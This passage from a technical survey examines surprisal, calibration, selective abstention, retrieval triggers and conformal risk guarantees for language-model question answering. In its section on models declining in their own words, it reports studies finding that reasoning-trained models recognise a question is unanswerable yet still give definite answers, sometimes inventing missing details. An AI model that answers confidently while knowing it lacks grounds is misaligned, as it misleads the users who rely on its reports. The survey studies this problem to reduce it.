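Some of these may not be errors. Yeom and colleagues graded answers by substring matching, which normally accepts any answer that contains an accepted wording. Yet one of their examples of an error is "George Washington Carver", where the right answer is George Washington. So it is unclear how the grading worked, and it may have rejected right answers whose wording wasn't listed. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy of 33% is also surprisingly low, given that Liu and colleagues measured 71% for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA alone. NQ-Open is harder, but that may not explain the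 whole gap.

The last column of the table avoids the problem of shared first tokens because it counts only errors whose first token fits no accepted wording. Their share of all errors also rises with model size, but it reaches only 6% in Qwen and 10% in Llama. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the number of such errors fell from 178 to 170, but their share rose because the total number of errors fell faster.

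### The separate effect of instruction tuning

The share of errors made when the right answer was available also rises in the Llama base models, from 18% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion, so this trend doesn't require tuning. The change in the confidence of these errors does depend on tuning. When the first token was wrong although the right answer was available, its average probability changed as follows:

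| Models | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tuned | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Qwen, base | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Llama, base | 0.26 | 0.33 |

A token with a probability of 0.31 has a surprisal of 1.7 bits, and one with a probability of 0.57 has 0.8 bits, so a threshold of 1 bit would flag the first and miss the second. Among these models, only those that were both large and instruction-tuned gave wrong answers much higher probabilities. The figures exclude the most confident errors because they cover only cases where the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, which limits any wrong token to 0.8.

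Tuning also concentrates the right answer's probability on one wording. In the typical error of this kind, the largest tuned models put 99% or more of that probability on a single token. Choosing the answer with the highest total probability across all its wordings therefore corrected only about 2% of these errors in these models, compared with 6% to 7% in their base versions.

Signals inside the model can grow stronger with model size, at least over some range. Yeom and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the first answer token, whether Qwen3.5 models would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. As model size increased from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.84 for tuned models and from 0.60 to 0.84 for base models. Yeom and colleagues did not report this test for the largest models, for which the AUROC of token probability was lowest.

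### Answers that do not reach the output

A model's middle layers may contain evidence for the right answer that has too little influence on the output. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tested for this in open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on PopQA questions. It applied the logit lens to the middle layers and checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other birthplaces. If so, the paper calls the answer readable.

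In eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the right answer was readable in 23% to 42% of the cases where the output favoured another token. A trained probe found it in 27% to 31% of cases, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels, so the middle layers carry some information about the answer. But the methods often gave different results on individual questions. The answer was found by all three methods (the logit lens, a corrected version of it and the trained probe) in only 10% to 16% of cases.

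Readability did not rise steadily with model size. With the logit lens, the share rose from 27% for Llama 3.2 1B to 42% for Llama 3.2 3B, then fell to 36% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The paper then edited the final internal state to give the right token as much support as it typically has when the model answers correctly. In the Qwen3 base models, this made the right token the most likely first token in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion. The increase doesn't show that the larger models had remembered more of the answers, because the edit supplies the right token. The edit also tended to work less often on readable answers than on unreadable ones whose first tokens had trailed by a similar margin. It often corrected the first token without correcting the complete answer, which was right in only 21% to 37% of the Qwen3 failures after the edit.

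A test with two prompt formats gives better evidence of memory. The researchers found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in the other. They then copied the internal state entering roughly the last quarter of the layers from the successful prompt into the failing one. Across the eight models, this restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. For these facts, the model had the information, and the format determined whether it reached the output. The test covers only 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model, and it can't be used as a detector because it requires a prompt that already gives the right answer.

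### Reasoning and frontier models

Written reasoning can help a model recall stored facts without any change in the model's size. In models trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those it had not encoded. Reasoning helped most with the facts that models were worst at recalling directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 percentage points for facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for those from the most-viewed fifth.

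Models trained to reason also gave right answers more consistently when they reasoned. But even with reasoning, more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts it had encoded. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether those errors had high or low surprisal.

The evidence on token probabilities and hidden states at different sizes comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Yeom and colleagues say they could not check their results on closed models because they lacked access to the full distribution over first tokens. For closed models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. In the test by Smith and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, slightly below the open DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.85. The developers of the three closed models do not disclose their sizes, so those models' scores can't be used to test the formula.

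The earlier test of GPT-5.4 by Pawar and colleagues is the closest evidence on surprisal from a recent closed model, but it does not isolate the effect of size because the models they compared also differ in training. None of these studies tested the frontier models released in the second half of 2026, so they can't show whether the trends in open models continue in those models.

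## When should a system answer, check, look up or abstain?

Once a system has scored an answer, it can give it to the user, work it out again, look for evidence or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how serious an error would be, and where a better answer could come from. Surprisal is evidence about the likelihood of error, but not about the other two.

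### Coverage and risk

The simplest policy is to answer when surprisal is below a threshold and to abstain otherwise. The policy's coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers.

Of the 100 hypothetical answers in the discussion of calibration, 40 had a surprisal of 0.15 bits, and 32 of those were right. Another 20 had a surprisal of 0.74 bits, and 10 were right. The remaining 40 had a surprisal of 1.51 bits, and 14 were right.

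| Answer if surprisal is below | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 40% | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 1 bit | 60% | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| 2 bits | 100% | 56 | 44 | 44% |

A higher threshold increases both coverage and risk. The risk is at least 20% at any threshold that lets the system answer, because the eight errors in the most confident group have the same surprisal as the correct answers in that group.

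In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found such a floor in practice. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two sets of medical questions, and tuned each threshold on separate questions. With Ministral 8B on the medical set BioASQ, neither mean surprisal nor semantic entropy could bring the risk down to 15% at any useful coverage. When they tuned the threshold to a strict target risk, the risk on new questions was well above that target.

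The floor dropped when the researchers added a probe that, much like P(IK), predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The improvement may be slightly overstated because they fitted the probe and the combined score on the same examples. AUROC can hide such a floor because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while a strict policy depends only on the answers with the lowest scores.

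### Confidence targets

Where to set the threshold depends on the cost of an error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating that cost in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence target. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

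which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula.) Guessing "São Paulo" for the obscure footballer, with $p = 0.35$, then has an expected score of 0.35 − 0.65 × 3 = −1.6, so the model should abstain. At $t = 0.25$, the same guess earns 0.13 points on average and is worth making.

A developer needs labelled answers to find out how often answers with a given surprisal are right, because an answer's probability can differ from its chance of being right. If the two were equal, a target of 0.75 would correspond to a surprisal threshold of $-\log_2 0.75$, or 0.42 bits. That threshold would reject "Charles Darwin", at 1.32 bits, only because the model splits its probability among several wordings.

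Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is this rule with $t = 0$. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. In the example above, answering all 100 questions earns 56 points, and answering only the 40 most confident earns 32. At $t = 0.75$, these policies score −76 and +8.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing. Stating the confidence target $t$ would also allow a new kind of check. A well-behaved model should abstain more often as $t$ rises, and a tester can verify this from its answers without access to any probabilities.

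### Matching the response to the error

A threshold can tell a system to distrust an answer, but not how to improve it.

| Problem | Surprisal of the wrong answer | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the context | higher if the model used the evidence, otherwise often low | reread the text or recompute |
| Weak memory | the same as for a right guess of the same kind | look for a document, or abstain |
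| Confident false belief | low | consult an outside source |
| False premise or missing information | often low | correct the premise or ask the user |

A system that retrieves a document whenever surprisal exceeds 1 bit would do so for "São Paulo" at 1.5 bits, where a document could help. But it would accept "five" as the museum's closing time at 0.51 bits from a model that did not use the notice, and it would accept a popular myth at 0.1 bits. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 bits would catch the museum error, but the system would then search for evidence it already has, when it only needs to add eight hours to ten o'clock. The myth would still pass, so the system needs some reason other than the score to check it, such as the harm an error could do.

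False premises are a separate problem because no answer to the question as asked would be right. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 Reddit questions from the CREPE dataset, half of which rested on a false premise. Answer confidence, computed from token log-probabilities, detected the false premises with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.58. Self-evaluation did little better, with 0.54 to 0.58 for P(True) and 0.54 to 0.66 for P(IK). Probes trained on hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.73.

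When told to look for false premises, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound ones. When only the 35% of questions selected by a probe came with that instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of challenges aimed at false ones would rise from 56% to 75%, which is a smaller improvement than the tripling of precision that the paper claims.

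Wagner also tried separate thresholds for answer confidence and for whether the question has an answer. On SelfAware, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, this policy kept 75% of Llama's right answers, compared with 31% for a confidence threshold alone. Both policies met the same limits, answering at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and letting through at most half of the wrong answers. But these percentages represent only 12 and 5 of 16 right answers, and the unanswerable questions were easy to recognize from their wording alone (AUROC 0.87).

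### Looking up the answer

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the context. An answer that would have depended on recall can then be checked against a text, as the footballer's birthplace could be checked against the press release, and surprisal can expose the answer if it is wrong.

The scoring rule also shows when a search is worthwhile. At $t = 0.75$, suppose that a document would raise the chance of a right answer about the obscure player to 0.9, for an expected score of 0.6. Without the document, the system would abstain and score 0, so the search is worth 0.6 points. If the system instead rates its answer 95% likely to be right, it expects 0.80 points without a search, and raising the chance to 97% would add only 0.08. But if that answer is a popular myth, its true expected score is close to −3. The system's estimate of a search's value is therefore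 lowest when it is confident in a false belief, even though a search would help most in that case.

Several methods use token uncertainty to decide when to search. According to *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), FLARE retrieves when a token's probability falls below a threshold, that is, when its surprisal is too high. DRAGIN also uses attention weights and ignores words such as "the". *L-RAG* (2026) averages the entropy of the first few answer tokens because the entropy of single tokens fluctuates too much. In *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025), the model writes a short draft without documents, and the system searches if the draft's entropy is high or the two leading tokens have similar logits. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) instead uses the confidence that the model states, which is available from any provider's API.

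*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 27 uncertainty scores and eight recent retrieval systems on six question-answering datasets. The uncertainty scores were often more efficient than the more complex systems and better at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval, with answers of comparable quality. This fits the earlier evidence on recall, because a retrieval trigger only has to detect weak recall, not identify which guesses are wrong.

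Token uncertainty still triggers some useless searches. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that entropy does not distinguish missing knowledge from inherent randomness. The question about jurors has four right answers, so a search would add nothing.

Retrieval also brings new errors. Liu and colleagues found that a false document can sharply lower accuracy. *Entropic Claim Resolution* (2026) points to benchmark results in which irrelevant or partial evidence made models more overconfident. A wrong document lowers the surprisal of the wrong answer, so the score can be falsely reassuring. A model may also answer from memory despite the retrieved text, as the earlier tests of memory against context showed. Different phrasings of a question can retrieve different documents, which can make the answers less consistent, as in the case of the bar owner Tarracino.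 If the search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

### Models that decline in their own words

In the policies above, a program outside the model decides when to abstain. A model can also write "I don't know" or a request for more information, and how often it does so depends on its training and instructions.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention in 20 models, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. The questions have unknown, outdated or subjective answers, false premises, or missing details. For example, a user gives a dog's prescribed dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention her weight. The omission is clear from the prompt alone, and the right response is to ask for the weight.

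The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size had almost no effect on average recall between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. The researchers compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Abstention recall was 24% lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left abstention recall unchanged on one set of mathematics problems and lowered it on another. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.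 *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

One likely cause is the reward used in training. In Tülu 3, a series of models published at each stage of training, abstention worsened after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correctness biases models towards definite answers, which would follow from the argument about grading. Neither paper tests training with a penalty for wrong answers, the obvious remedy. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall without much loss of precision.

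The finding on reasoning rests on two pairs of open models, both from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The abstention labels came from Llama 3.1 8B and matched human labels 88% of the time. The benchmark also scores only the text of the responses, so it doesn't show whether surprisal would have flagged the answers that the models should have withheld.

### Guarantees and what they assume

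A threshold that meets a target on past questions may miss it on new ones by chance. Conformal methods use a calibration set of questions with known answers to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Many guarantee that a set of candidate answers contains an acceptable one, but *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that this generally does not limit the error rate among the single answers a system accepts.

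*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a guarantee for single answers scored by perplexity. If a developer wants to answer 40% of questions, the threshold is set so that about 40% of the calibration answers have a perplexity at or below it. With $n$ calibration questions, coverage on new questions then lies between 40% and 40% plus $1/(n+1)$. The guaranteed accuracy is roughly the share of calibration answers below the threshold that are right. If 300 of 400 are right, it is about 75%. However, the derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. The two match only on average over many such sets, so the guarantee has no margin for a calibration set that is unusually easy.

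A guarantee also can't improve a weak score. On six datasets with Gemma 3 4B, perplexity had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.71, and P(True) between 0.50 and 0.70. Perplexity did worst on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, perhaps because the answers take several steps to derive. A classifier trained on labelled answers, using token confidence and measurements of the hidden states, reached 0.71 to 0.86. Its average accuracy on answered questions was 75%, the highest of the methods compared.

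Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add the missing margin. If a threshold accepts $n$ calibration answers, of which $w$ are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true risk is no more than

$$\frac{w}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ and 10 errors in 200 answers, the observed risk is 5% and the upper bound on the risk is 13.7%. With 100 errors in 2,000 answers, the observed risk is the same but the bound falls to 7.7%. The method picks the highest threshold whose bound is below the target risk, or reports that none exists. The proof replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$ to account for trying $K$ thresholds. The experiments omit this correction and try every observed score as a threshold, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

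These experiments used semantic entropy over ten samples as the signal, not surprisal. The researchers tested seven models on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, with 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets. The table gives TriviaQA results for a tighter version of the bound. Risk and coverage are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate without abstention | Target 5%: risk, coverage | Splits with no threshold | Target 10%: risk, coverage |
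|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2%, 72% | 0 | 9.0%, 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.5% | 3.7%, 39% | 4 | 9.1%, 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.3% | 3.8%, 24% | 34 | 8.6%, 52% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 5.7%, 30% | 99 | 8.6%, 57% |

For Vicuna 7B, the only threshold found for the 5% target did not meet that target. This does not violate the theorem, because finding no threshold also counts as success. But a developer who finds a threshold after failing many times to find one should trust it less than the stated probability suggests.

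The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as an error. Here an answer counted as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, so an answer with the wrong year or name might pass. A lenient grader could help explain why Llama 3.1 8B's error rate is only 11.5%, while Llama 3 8B got 29% of TriviaQA questions wrong in the study by Liu and colleagues.

Both methods assume exchangeability, which in practice means that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Suppose 95% of the calibration questions ask for the birthplaces of famous footballers, which the model always gets right, and 5% ask for those of obscure footballers, which it gets wrong 65% of the time. Answering every question then has a risk of 3.3%, which meets a target of 5%. If 40% of users' questions are about obscure footballers, the same policy has a risk of 26%.

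*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops this assumption by adjusting the policy as feedback on answers arrives. The guaranteed gap to the target shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the gap takes four times as many questions. But this guarantee also covers only the average. If the questions keep their original mix and the overall risk stays at 3.3%, 65% of the answers about obscure players are still wrong.
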